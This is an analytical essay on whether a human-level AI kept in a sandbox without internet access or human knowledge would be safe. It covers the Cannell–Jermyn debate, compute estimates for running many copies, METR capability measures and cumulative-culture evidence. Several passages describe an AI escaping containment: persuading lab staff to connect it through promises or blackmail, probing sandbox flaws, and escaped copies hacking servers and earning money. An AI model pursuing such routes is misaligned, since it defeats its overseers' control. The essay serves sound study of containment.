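# How much risk a human-level AI poses in a sandbox, without the internet or human knowledge

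## The claim and its six premises

A sandbox is an isolated environment that stops a program from affecting anything outside it. Engineers use sandboxes to run code they do not trust. The program can use some of the machine's processor and memory, and perhaps some files, but the surrounding software blocks it from opening network connections or touching other programs. Writers on AI safety have long asked whether a sandbox would make it safe to run and study a human-level AI, meaning a system about as capable as a skilled person across most intellectual tasks. Some argue that it would, provided the system is also developed without the internet or accumulated human knowledge. They hold that an AI of ordinary human ability could do almost no catastrophic harm under these conditions, and that the danger begins when someone gives it both internet access and human knowledge. Critics doubt that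 anyone will build such a system and keep it isolated, and some doubt that its makers would learn much from watching it.

Catastrophic harm means the death of very large numbers of people, or a loss of human control over society that people could not undo. A ruined server or a swindled employee is far less serious, though either might lead to catastrophic harm.

### The exchange between Cannell and Jermyn

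A short version of the dispute appeared in 2022, in the comments under an essay by Adam Jermyn, who later worked at the AI company Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. The essay discussed the timing of a "sharp left turn", the point at which a system's abilities outgrow its alignment (its tendency to do what its makers want) and it starts to exploit flaws in what they taught it. Jermyn thought the worst time for this was near human level, because researchers would then lack two advantages they could have at other levels. If weak models went wrong first, researchers could easily study the failures, and if only strongly superhuman models went wrong, researchers would already have had superhuman help.

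Jacob Cannell disagreed with the bleak view of the middle case. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes describes him as a prolific blogger on AI safety and neuroscience who was running a startup at the time. Cannell thought that researchers could study deception and failed alignment at human level perfectly well inside simulated worlds, and that containing a human-level system in a correctly built simulation was probably easy. His reasons were that the builders decide everything the simulated agents know, and could limit them to what people knew in 1000 BC, and that the builders can monitor the agents' inner monologue automatically and in full. He asked how such an agent would escape when it would first have to realise that it was in a simulation, and how Jermyn himself would escape if he were in one now.

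That last question is a strong one, because an educated person today knows the hypothesis that the world is a simulation, knows a good deal about computers, and still has no idea where to start. But the comparison applies only to an agent that has as little evidence about the machine it runs on as a person has about any machine running the universe. A system that has read manuals for its own operating system has more evidence than that.

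Jermyn expected human-level systems to be of that better-informed kind. He wrote that they would look something like large language models, and that their makers would control the training text but not select it by hand. The text would contain plenty about programming computers and manipulating people. He also wrote that no tools existed for reading a model's thoughts. His best guess was that containment would fail because the model persuaded someone in the laboratory to connect it to the internet. It might argue that the connection would help with a project, promise payment later, or use blackmail.

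Cannell then conceded much of this. He agreed that a model that had learned from the internet, or had full access to it, could be very hard to contain. He thought this supported his own argument, because a system that is hard to contain is hard to test, and he did not expect an untested design to turn out well. He therefore considered it deeply unwise to give untested AI humanity's store of knowledge. He also thought it nearly impossible for an agent to talk someone round if it has no notion of a laboratory or an internet and does not suspect that it is in a simulation.

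Jermyn and Cannell agreed that an AI with human knowledge might escape its sandbox, but they disagreed about whether anyone would ever build one without that knowledge. Jermyn pointed to commercial pressure and to WebGPT, an OpenAI system that already answered questions by browsing the web, and saw no obvious way to stop the trend. Cannell replied that a trend in the wrong direction is no argument against changing direction. Both can be right, because Jermyn was predicting what laboratories would do, while Cannell was describing what they could do if they chose.

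### What a language model learns, and how

Jermyn's forecast depends on how language models acquire their abilities, which nobody programs in directly. As Jermyn explains in a later post, a model develops its own strategies for solving problems while it trains on large amounts of data.

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The pretraining data is a very large body of text, most of it public. A program shows the model a stretch of this text and has it assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every possible fragment of a word). The program then looks up the word that came next and computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. The penalty is about 0.7 if the probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the penalty a little smaller, then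 moves on to the next stretch. Later, shorter stages of training turn the resulting predictor, called the base model, into something that answers questions and carries out tasks.

Learning to predict words can produce something like understanding because text is about things, and a model predicts better if it has picked up some of the regularities in those things. For example, a model that can do the chemistry in an exercise can more easily predict how the exercise ends. Cannell accepts this, and argues in *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies* that such learning can recover human thoughts from language much as it can recover the three-dimensional world from flat images. He also writes that abilities come "almost entirely from pretraining", including the knowledge of its own situation that a model would need to scheme against its makers.

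A language model learns its skills and its information from the same text, so one cannot tell from a finished model how intelligent it would have been if it had been trained on no text.

### Knowledge and reach

The claim combines two restrictions that people often confuse. A knowledge restriction limits what a system learns about the world, in training or afterwards. An access restriction limits its reach, meaning what it can act on outside its environment, such as websites, other computers, money and people. The two are easy to confuse because the internet provides both knowledge and reach. A system on the live internet can change things as well as read them. A cached web, which is a store of copied pages that the system can read without contacting the real sites, provides knowledge but almost no reach.

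In an example from Jermyn's essay, a model with no gift for original research, but good at making and carrying out plans, uses freely available information to produce a pathogen that people already know how to make, and spreads it with competent, unremarkable logistics. The plan requires both knowledge (the freely available information) and reach (the materials, equipment and couriers). If the model loses either one, the plan stalls, at least until the model finds a substitute.

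Crossing the two restrictions gives four cases.

| Case | What the system knows | What it can act on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant and sealed | Only what its builders put into its world | Nothing outside, except through the people who watch it | Cannell's simulated agents, with the knowledge of 1000 BC |
| Taught and sealed | Much of what people have written down | Nothing outside, except through the people who read its output | A language model on a machine with no network connection |
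| Ignorant and connected | Little at first, more as it learns to read | Websites, other computers, money, people | An agent from a simulated world with the controls of a real browser |
| Taught and connected | Much of what people have written down | Websites, other computers, money, people | Today's deployed agents, which browse, run code and send messages |

The table shows the extreme cases, and real systems can fall anywhere between them. The claim covers only the ignorant and sealed case, but many arguments on both sides use evidence from the other cases. An accident with a deployed agent does not refute Cannell, and a language model's good behaviour on a disconnected machine does not support him, because that model has learned a great deal of human knowledge. Cannell himself doubts that a sandbox alone would contain a taught and sealed system, one that has read the internet, so his claim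 depends largely on the AI's ignorance.

The people in the third column are easy to overlook. A sandbox is useful only if someone reads its results, and that person can act in the physical world, spend money and use the internet. Jermyn's guess about persuasion is about the AI's influence on this person.

### An earlier version

Before Cannell, *Safe Baby AGI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, 2015) also placed the danger at the moment when a system gains access to human knowledge. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle tasks its designers did not foresee.) The paper responds to the fear of a fast takeoff, in which a roughly human-level AI improves itself enormously within days, hours or even seconds. It argues that to grow this fast, the system would have to acquire more or better hardware, software, knowledge or skill. For example, learning to read or gaining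 internet access, "whichever comes last", would let it take in vast amounts of knowledge, if its hardware and software allowed.

A system can learn from text only if it can read and has access to text. Growth starts when both conditions hold, so withholding either one is enough to prevent it. Bieger and colleagues mention boxing (that is, sandboxing), virtual worlds, resets and monitoring as ways to do so. They answer the standard objection, that a superior intelligence would charm its jailers or hide how clever it was, by arguing that a system at the stage of a baby could do neither. They add that its makers would have time to intervene, since even the boldest predictions don't have a machine going from harmless to existentially threatening in a single step. They do not consider deliberate misuse by people.

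*Safe Baby AGI* only partly supports the later claim. The AI it describes is harmless largely because it is immature, and a human-level AI is by definition mature. Once an AI can plan and argue like a skilled adult, the objection that it could charm its jailers applies again, and the remaining answer is the AI's ignorance. The paper also treats the internet chiefly as a source of knowledge and says little about it as a means of action, so its illustration doesn't cover an agent that uses a connection to spend money or send orders.

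Language models have also changed the expected order of events. Bieger and colleagues follow Alan Turing's suggestion of a "child" machine that begins with very little and learns what its teachers choose to show it. A language model is trained on a large share of human writing before it can hold a conversation, and it needs no internet connection for this because its developers supply the text. By then, it has already acquired much of the human knowledge that Bieger and colleagues hoped to control. A live connection would still let it act outside the sandbox and find information too recent or obscure to have been in the training text.

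### The six premises

No single writer sets the whole argument out in steps. Put together from these sources, it has six:

1. The system is no more able than a person in any respect that matters.
2. A mind without inherited knowledge can do little, and it cannot work out what its builders have withheld.
3. Builders can withhold that knowledge from a system that is still worth testing.
4. Catastrophic harm needs channels to the outside world, and the sandbox removes them.
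5. The sandbox stays closed.
6. Behaviour inside the sandbox supports conclusions about behaviour outside it.

Premises 1 to 5 support the claim that the arrangement is safe, and premise 6 supports the separate claim that it is useful. A sandboxed AI without human knowledge might be harmless, yet its builders might learn nothing from it about the systems they mean to release.

Cannell treats the first premise as close to a matter of definition, while Jermyn objects that laboratories will want to run such systems fast. Cannell does not hold to the premise strictly in his own plans. His proposal for simulated test worlds, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, includes final tests on agents scaled up "perhaps even to a bit beyond human level (in some respects)". The safety of those tests depends on how far the agents exceed human level, and in which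 respects.

The second premise makes two assertions, and either could be false on its own. The first is about what a mind can do with very little to build on, like a genius in an ancient village. The second is about what an agent can infer. Even if it starts with nothing, it might work out a good deal from the world its builders put it in, perhaps including that somebody built it.

The difficult part of the third premise is keeping a system ignorant while making it capable enough to be "worth testing". A chess program knows nothing about the modern world, but it isn't dangerous enough to need a sandbox. If abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, as Cannell says, then removing human knowledge from a language model's training text also removes much of its ability. In 2022 Cannell avoided this problem by denying that a human-level AI would be a language model. He thought it would contain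 one, as the brain contains language areas, but that its other capacities would not come from making the language part bigger. Today's most capable systems do have a language model at their core, so the problem remains for them. One of Cannell's correspondents, in the same collection of comments, thinks it is probably very hard to train a system that can replace top human experts but doesn't understand that it is an AI, even for developers willing to fall well behind their competitors. The correspondent thinks this is more feasible at lower levels of ability.

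The fourth and fifth premises both concern containment. The fourth is about whether mass harm is possible without a network, a bank account or a willing helper. The fifth is about whether a given sandbox stays closed, which depends on staff as well as software, because even a perfectly designed sandbox fails if an employee plugs in a network cable.

The safety claim does not logically need all five premises. If harm requires outside channels, and the sandbox removes them and stays closed, then even a brilliant and well-read system can do no harm, and the first three premises are unnecessary. But Cannell's concession shows that he does not fully trust the sandbox to stay closed. He relies partly on the system's ignorance to keep it closed, since an agent that has never heard of a laboratory is unlikely to bribe a technician.

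This means the two safeguards together protect less than they appear to. Suppose the ignorance fails one time in ten and the sandbox fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both happen one time in a hundred. But if a system that has learned about laboratories, networks and people gets out eight times in ten, both happen in 0.1 × 0.8 of cases, or eight in a hundred. These figures are invented, but the dependence between the failures follows from Cannell's own argument, since he expects a system that knows about the internet to be much harder to hold.

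Keeping the agents ignorant also weakens the sixth premise. Cannell defends testing in simulation as ordinary engineering, pointing out that car makers do it and that states no longer test nuclear weapons in reality. The analogy holds to the extent that the simulated thing resembles the real one. But *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* predicts that AGI will grow up immersed in human culture and absorb human knowledge, most of which the agents in its test worlds would lack. The correspondent who doubted that an expert system could be kept unaware raises the same concern about scheming. If a measure prevents scheming in a model that does not understand its situation well enough to scheme in the relevant way, that does not show that the measure works.

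A laboratory can also test a system trained on uncurated modern text in a sandbox, so Cannell went too far in telling Jermyn that such training amounts to giving up on testing alignment at all. The tested system would be much closer to the one the laboratory will release. But the test would lose the protection that the system's ignorance provides, so its safety would depend almost entirely on the fourth and fifth premises.

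## What "human-level" has to mean

Premise 1 requires a system that is no more able than a person in any respect that matters. Calling a machine "human-level" doesn't show that it meets this requirement, because the word has at least four readings:

- the system equals one person on each task;
- the system equals a person on average, with some skills far above the human standard and others far below it;
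- each copy equals a person, but runs much faster than a person thinks;
- each copy equals a person, but very many copies run at once.

If the system matches the same person on every task, the safety claim looks sound, because a lone prisoner with no tools, no visitors and no idea what the building is for seldom harms anyone outside it. But a system that matches a professional in every field, programming like a programmer and doing chemistry like a chemist, has a combination of skills that no individual has. It must have learned chemistry from somewhere, though, so an AI kept ignorant of human knowledge would have less of this advantage.

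A system can be human-level on average and still be far better than humans at a dangerous skill. Suppose ten skills count equally, and a system scores half the human level on nine of them and 5.5 times the human level on the tenth. Its average is (9 × 0.5 + 5.5) / 10 = 1, the human level. The tenth skill poses no danger to the sandbox if it is writing poetry, but because the sandbox is made of software, a system with that much skill at finding software flaws would be a superhuman attacker. In *Set Sail For Fail?*, a 2022 Nintil essay on how AI could do great harm without science-fiction technology, José Luis Ricón similarly writes that a dangerous system need not be able to compose poems or fold clothes, as long as it has the skills that matter in a contest over resources.

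Speed mainly affects what the watchers can do. In the sixteen hours between one working day and the next, a copy that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person does 1,600 hours of thinking, or forty working weeks. It could use that time to probe the sandbox or prepare what to say to the first person who returns, but not to do anything that needs the outside world. Ricón remarks that a small data centre in the middle of the Amazonian jungle could do nothing of interest, however capable the AI on it. So the safety claim can still hold for a fast AI, but only if the sandbox withstands far more attempts than one person could make.

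Having many copies of an AI helps with some kinds of work more than others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a Berkeley nonprofit's running record of what AI agents can do, explains why a thousand one-hour problems are not equivalent to a thousand-hour task. A thousand workers can divide up the separate problems, but each step of a long task may depend on what the previous step revealed. Much of the search for security holes in a program is easy to divide, so many ordinary copies threaten a sandbox more than one copy does. Copies can also cooperate, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the software site Hugging Face in July 2026.

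### Jermyn's objection and the hardware reply

Jermyn doubted containment most for agents that are faster or have more memory than people. He thought laboratories would want to run some agents fast to get a lot of serial work done, where each step has to wait for the one before.

Cannell gave three answers. The first was that an agent with large advantages in speed or memory is not human-level by definition. A laboratory could accept that definition and still not know whether its own agent is human-level. His second answer was that an agent with twice human speed must come after an agent with human speed. That is probably right, but it helps only if the laboratory stops to test the slower agent before it builds the faster one. His third answer was that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, are much better at running many agents side by side than at speeding up a single agent.

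This is because a chip can calculate much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory. A model's weights, the numbers it has learned, are stored in memory. To produce one word, the chip must fetch every weight and use it in a small calculation. According to *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, a 2022 chip can do up to 10^15 operations a second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes a second from memory.

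A hypothetical model has 100 billion weights of one byte each. Fetching them all from memory takes 10^11 / 10^12 = 0.1 seconds. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per weight, takes 2 × 10^11 / 10^15 = 0.0002 seconds. So the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory, and the model produces ten words a second.

Now suppose 500 copies of this model work on 500 different problems. They use the same weights, so the chip can fetch each weight once and apply it to all 500 problems. Fetching still takes 0.1 seconds. The arithmetic now takes 500 × 0.0002 = 0.1 seconds, and the chip can do it while it fetches. Total output rises from ten words a second to 5,000, but each copy still produces only ten.

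In practice the gain is smaller, because each copy also needs its own memory for its current task. Cannell estimates that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at human speed or better, provided they share most of their skills and memories. He calls a large serial speedup "less likely". A laboratory can run the agents somewhat faster by dividing the weights among several chips, so that each chip fetches only a share, but the chips must then keep passing results to one another, which adds delays.

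This reply counts against one very fast mind, but it still implies that many copies will be cheap and that a group of them could learn quickly. Cannell considers placing a hundred copies in separate simulated worlds and pooling what they learn. Each copy would think at an ordinary pace, but the group would gather a century of experience in a year, and Cannell notes that the copies would learn almost a hundred times faster than one would otherwise expect.

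According to METR, current AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. This is well short of a hundredfold, so it does not refute Cannell's forecast. METR attributes much of this lead to agents taking fewer steps, because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. They have less to look up because they have already learned so much, so a system without human knowledge would lose that part of the advantage.

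### Several hundred million copies

In a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky assumed an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. He estimated that its makers could use the computing power that had trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

The calculation uses two inputs that Karnofsky adapted from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report on the computing power that advanced AI might require. Training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 317 million years. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run about 317 million copies for a year, equal in number to about 6 percent of the five billion people of working age. If training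 took four months, the same machines could run about 950 million copies at once.

The number of copies depends heavily on the inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running one copy takes about a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate, and raising that input tenfold on its own would cut the number of copies to 32 million. He says that using all of the report's central assumptions would give a higher number than his, because they also raise the compute needed for training.

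Ricón objects that the calculation leaves out memory. He tests the method on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which he assumes was trained on 1,024 graphics processors. He calculates that these chips could do enough arithmetic to run 125,000 copies at one word a second, though his inputs give about 83,000 (2.9 × 10^16 operations a second divided by 3.5 × 10^11 operations per word). But each copy takes up 350 gigabytes of memory, and the chips had 32 gigabytes each, or 32,768 gigabytes in total, which is enough for about 90 copies.

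Copies of the same model can share one stored set of weights, which weakens this objection. Memory can hold 90 complete sets, but each set can serve many copies, as in the example of the 500 problems. The limit is therefore between 90 and 83,000, depending on how much working memory each copy needs. Ricón accepts that better engineering might allow a hundred times his figure, but not hundreds of millions. He also thinks that population size matters little, since one capable system that could break into data centres would be enough to cause serious trouble.

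Others object that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky replies in a Cold Takes post that the AIs could make money by trading, hide what they were doing on their owners' machines, or recruit human allies to rent servers for them. He compares them to a vast population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation "just by using the Internet". In that post he assumes, without arguing for it, that the AIs want to do this and coordinate with one another.

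Most of these routes require access to the outside world. The AIs Karnofsky describes have human knowledge and an internet connection, so his argument does not show that the same number of copies would be dangerous in a sealed sandbox without either. It does show that "human-level" sets no limit on a system's total ability. The builders choose how many copies run inside a sandbox, but they lose that control if even one gets out. Karnofsky describes how a single escaped AI could break into enough servers to copy itself, earn money and rent more servers.

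Companies reported far smaller numbers in 2026. Anthropic said about 30,000 agents ran at once on its most-used internal platform, roughly one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's 317 million. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is for agents in use on a single platform and the second is a theoretical maximum for a machine nobody has built. Still, 30,000 skilled workers would make a large company, and no ordinary team could read everything they wrote.

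Today's agents are not yet worth a skilled worker each. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on figures that OpenAI published in November, says that agents at the company do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep the agents, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If six people with agents are worth ten without, nearly six days of agent work adds only as much as two-thirds of a colleague to each person. This rough calculation, based on a survey of opinion, suggests that today's copies cannot be counted as if each were a person.

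Evidence from Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR review, published on 5 November, that estimated the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI. But Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, and bottlenecks such as the time experiments take could also limit the speedup, so the estimate doesn't measure the ability of a single agent.

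### How uneven present systems are

The best-known attempt to measure AI ability on a human scale is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly the form *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent has a one-half chance of success on a task that takes a person time *h*.

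*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports that the horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for the last figure was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

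METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

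This is not the same as the ability of an employee who works unsupervised for a week. METR stresses that its human testers come to each task without background, like a new hire, and that its original tasks were cleaner than most paid work. Performance is uneven even within software. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

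Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 percent success rate is no evidence of reliability. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks contrived and the human sample small and biased. He also cites METR's admission that very few of its tasks penalize mistakes. Reliability matters in a sandbox because a closely watched agent that fails to escape may not get a second attempt. But an agent that can keep trying unnoticed needs to succeed only once, so even a low success rate is dangerous.

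In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's. OpenAI's November figures support him. Its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. They therefore succeed half the time on tasks of around two or three hours, compared with a working week on METR's new tasks. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

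AI models are clearly weak at judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and that the METR staff who scored the tests found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *AI #196*, dated 26 November, the newsletter writer Zvi calls AIs "remarkably bad" at writing, though he also reports that Anthropic's Claude and a human mathematician had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics.

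Cybersecurity is among the strengths. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, one level above High in the company's scheme, and said that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI made the classification itself, but cybersecurity is one of the skills that matter most for sandbox security.

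No existing system is human-level in the sense that premise 1 needs. Existing systems fit best as human-level "on average", which allows a system to be worse than a novice at designing a test and better than nearly everyone at attacking software. The builders of a sandbox can limit speed and numbers by running a single copy at an ordinary pace, as long as the sandbox holds. They have no similar way to even out a system's skills, but they could try to remove the dangerous ones by withholding the knowledge behind them.

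## How much ability comes from inherited knowledge

Withholding knowledge makes an AI safer only if its dangerous abilities depend on that knowledge. Cannell thinks they do. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, he imagines a genius such as Albert Einstein or John von Neumann growing up in a village around 400 BCE. He writes that the child would at best become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and more probably an unknown farmer. Either way, he puts the containment risk "near epsilon", meaning negligibly small.

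Cannell thinks an agent's adult ability depends mainly on its initial design, the data it has learned from, and how much computation it has spent on learning. The simulated test worlds he calls "simboxes" would supply only primitive data, so even an agent with an excellent design would stay weak until someone gave it modern knowledge and more hardware.

History cannot confirm the "near epsilon" estimate. Nobody in antiquity is known to have escaped from a simulation, but that is evidence only if antiquity was inside one. The cleverest people in antiquity built no computers, but a person who could never build a computer might still find a flaw in one by chance.

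The village also has an old culture, with language, counting, trade, law and war. Alexander of Macedon, born in 356 BCE, conquered the Persian Empire with the knowledge of his day because he had an army. A mind that knows nothing of modern technology can therefore still be formidable among its neighbours. In a simbox, though, the army would be simulated too, so the conquest would hurt nobody outside.

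### The man in the cave

A harsher thought experiment removes the village. Two people debating AI risk online imagined an immortal prehistoric man sitting in a cave. One said that the man could build a nuclear weapon if he had the internet and could do fifty thousand years of thinking in five hours, about 88 million times normal speed. The other, a scientist, was unimpressed, because people have already built such weapons and an ordinary person with the internet could find out how.

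The scientist then asked whether the man could produce a blueprint for an atomic bomb that would work without changes if he had a million years but no internet, and both said no.

The scientist's reason was that thought cannot replace measurement. The man in the cave could not get most of the chemical elements, so he could not work out the periodic table. His memories of rocks and stars are consistent with a vast number of possible worlds, each with its own chemistry, and he cannot tell which one he lives in by thinking harder. Knowing the right equations would not be enough either. Nobody can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for a crystal, so physicists use approximations and need experiments to find out which ones work. Predicting the properties of a single defect in a crystal takes days on a supercomputer, and the result is only approximate.

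The scientist and the opponent disagreed once the question was about an AI. Asked whether an AI with a stored snapshot of the internet could design a weapon to kill everyone, the scientist said no. The opponent said maybe, and added that such an AI would very likely escape. The opponent also expected an AI connected to the internet to run experiments by writing to people who work in laboratories, which would require contact with the outside world as well as knowledge.

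The argument from measurement is strong for bombs and germs but weak for mathematics, which a person could in principle do alone with only something to write on.

### Starving where others lived well

Anthropologists have evidence from real people through their study of cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that a society builds up over generations. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that no individual is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat.

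Their best-known case is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. When food ran short the men set out on foot, and all of them died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for almost a thousand years, and the local name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

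A newcomer could hardly guess these techniques, and someone who knew all but one of the steps might still catch nothing. To catch a seal in winter, a hunter found a breathing hole under the snow and smelled it to check that a seal still used it. He felt out its shape with a curved piece of antler, hung a bit of down over the opening, and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. Then he struck with a harpoon whose detachable head was tied to a line.

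Lack of local knowledge may not be the only reason Franklin's men died. Boyd and colleagues mention possible lead poisoning from the tinned food, and the expedition had to feed more than a hundred men in a place where the Inuit lived in small groups. Henrich adds, in the Maclean's interview *Humans’ capacity for culture is the key to our success*, that Franklin would not consult the Inuit because he thought they were ignorant.

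The case of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland is harder to explain away. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed their older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years afterwards the group had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears), and their numbers fell. They remembered these tools but could not make them. When migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back around 1862, the group adopted them at once.

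Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, extend the argument from survival to invention. They hold that new ideas come mostly from luck, from combining existing ideas and from small improvements. Even a genius living in a small village would therefore have few ideas to combine. A society invents faster when more people exchange ideas, copy one another accurately, and differ enough to have something to exchange.

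Laboratory experiments support this. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015), people built virtual artefacts alongside software learners. Individual reasoning mattered a lot, but groups produced more complex artefacts than any isolated person could in the same time. The review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment with tasks such as tying complex knots. Chains of learners made markedly more progress when each newcomer could watch five predecessors instead of one.

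### What carries over to machines

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued against a fast takeoff through runaway self-improvement, as Bieger and colleagues had. In his summary, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says that intelligence depends on its situation, that the current bottleneck is the environment rather than the brain, and that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation. If so, a better brain gains little in a poor environment, as Cannell's argument requires. MIRI, a California institute that had long warned of an intelligence explosion, soon responded with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

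Human ability also depends on the brain, not just the environment. In the 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee beside their infant son for nine months. She learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never to speak. Something in the human brain lets people absorb a culture and also create one. People a hundred thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today, and their descendants developed writing, physics and nuclear weapons with no outside teacher. So uninstructed minds can produce the knowledge that people now inherit, if there are enough of them and they have enough time.

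Any conclusion about AI depends on assuming that a group of AIs would be no better than people at building up knowledge, and there are reasons to doubt that. A person's skill dies with them unless someone has learned it, which is how the Polar Inuit lost the kayak, but a laboratory can keep backups of a model. People also pass on skills slowly, through speech and demonstration, while Cannell expects AI agents to share what they have learned by copying the connections inside their networks.

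Copying reduces variety. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) report in *What Makes Us Smart?* that Americans with the same surname produced more patents when they lived in more diverse counties. They also describe how a population with too many connections can settle early on a poor solution and stop looking for a better one. This problem may be severe among a thousand copies of one model. Cannell warns that compressing agents' minds together too far would produce a hive mind that explores too little.

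Cannell credits humanity with the compressed knowledge of 100 billion lifetimes, or roughly three trillion years of experience at thirty years each. A thousand agents living at human speed would need three billion years to match that, and even the 317 million copies in Karnofsky's estimate would need about 9,500. Invention requires less experience than these figures imply, because most people spent their lives growing food and relearning what their parents knew. Still, a few agents would be unlikely to reinvent modern science in a few simulated decades, and any physics they did discover would be the physics of the simbox.

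### AlphaGo Zero

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and compete for territory. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from records of human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. The next year David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. It describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, starting with the rules and random moves.

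Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability *p* for each possible move, along with a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move in training, the program explored 1,600 possible continuations, using the network to choose promising moves and to judge the positions they led to. This search corrected some of the network's mistakes and so gave a better set of probabilities, π. When the game ended, the program knew the true result, *z*. It then adjusted the network to reduce

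(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π ln *p*

along with a small term that keeps the network's internal numbers from growing too large. The squared part penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. The rest works like the penalty in language-model pretraining, except that the target comes from the program's own search and not from a person's next word. A better network makes the search better, and the search then gives the network a better target.

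After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for forty days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version. Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on games by human experts. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

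So a system can surpass everything a culture has learned about a subject without inheriting any of it. This contradicts the strongest version of the village argument, that ability has to come from other people's knowledge. Cannell does not need that version, because he counts an agent's own experience as training data. AlphaGo Zero's experience was 4.9 million games, which would take a person 4,900 years at a thousand games a year.

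Such experience is unusually easy to get in Go. The rules let a computer work out exactly what the board will look like after any move. Every game ends with a clear winner, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. Chemistry and deception offer nothing comparable, because no simulator predicts every reaction correctly, and nobody has a scoring rule for whether a particular lie would persuade a particular technician.

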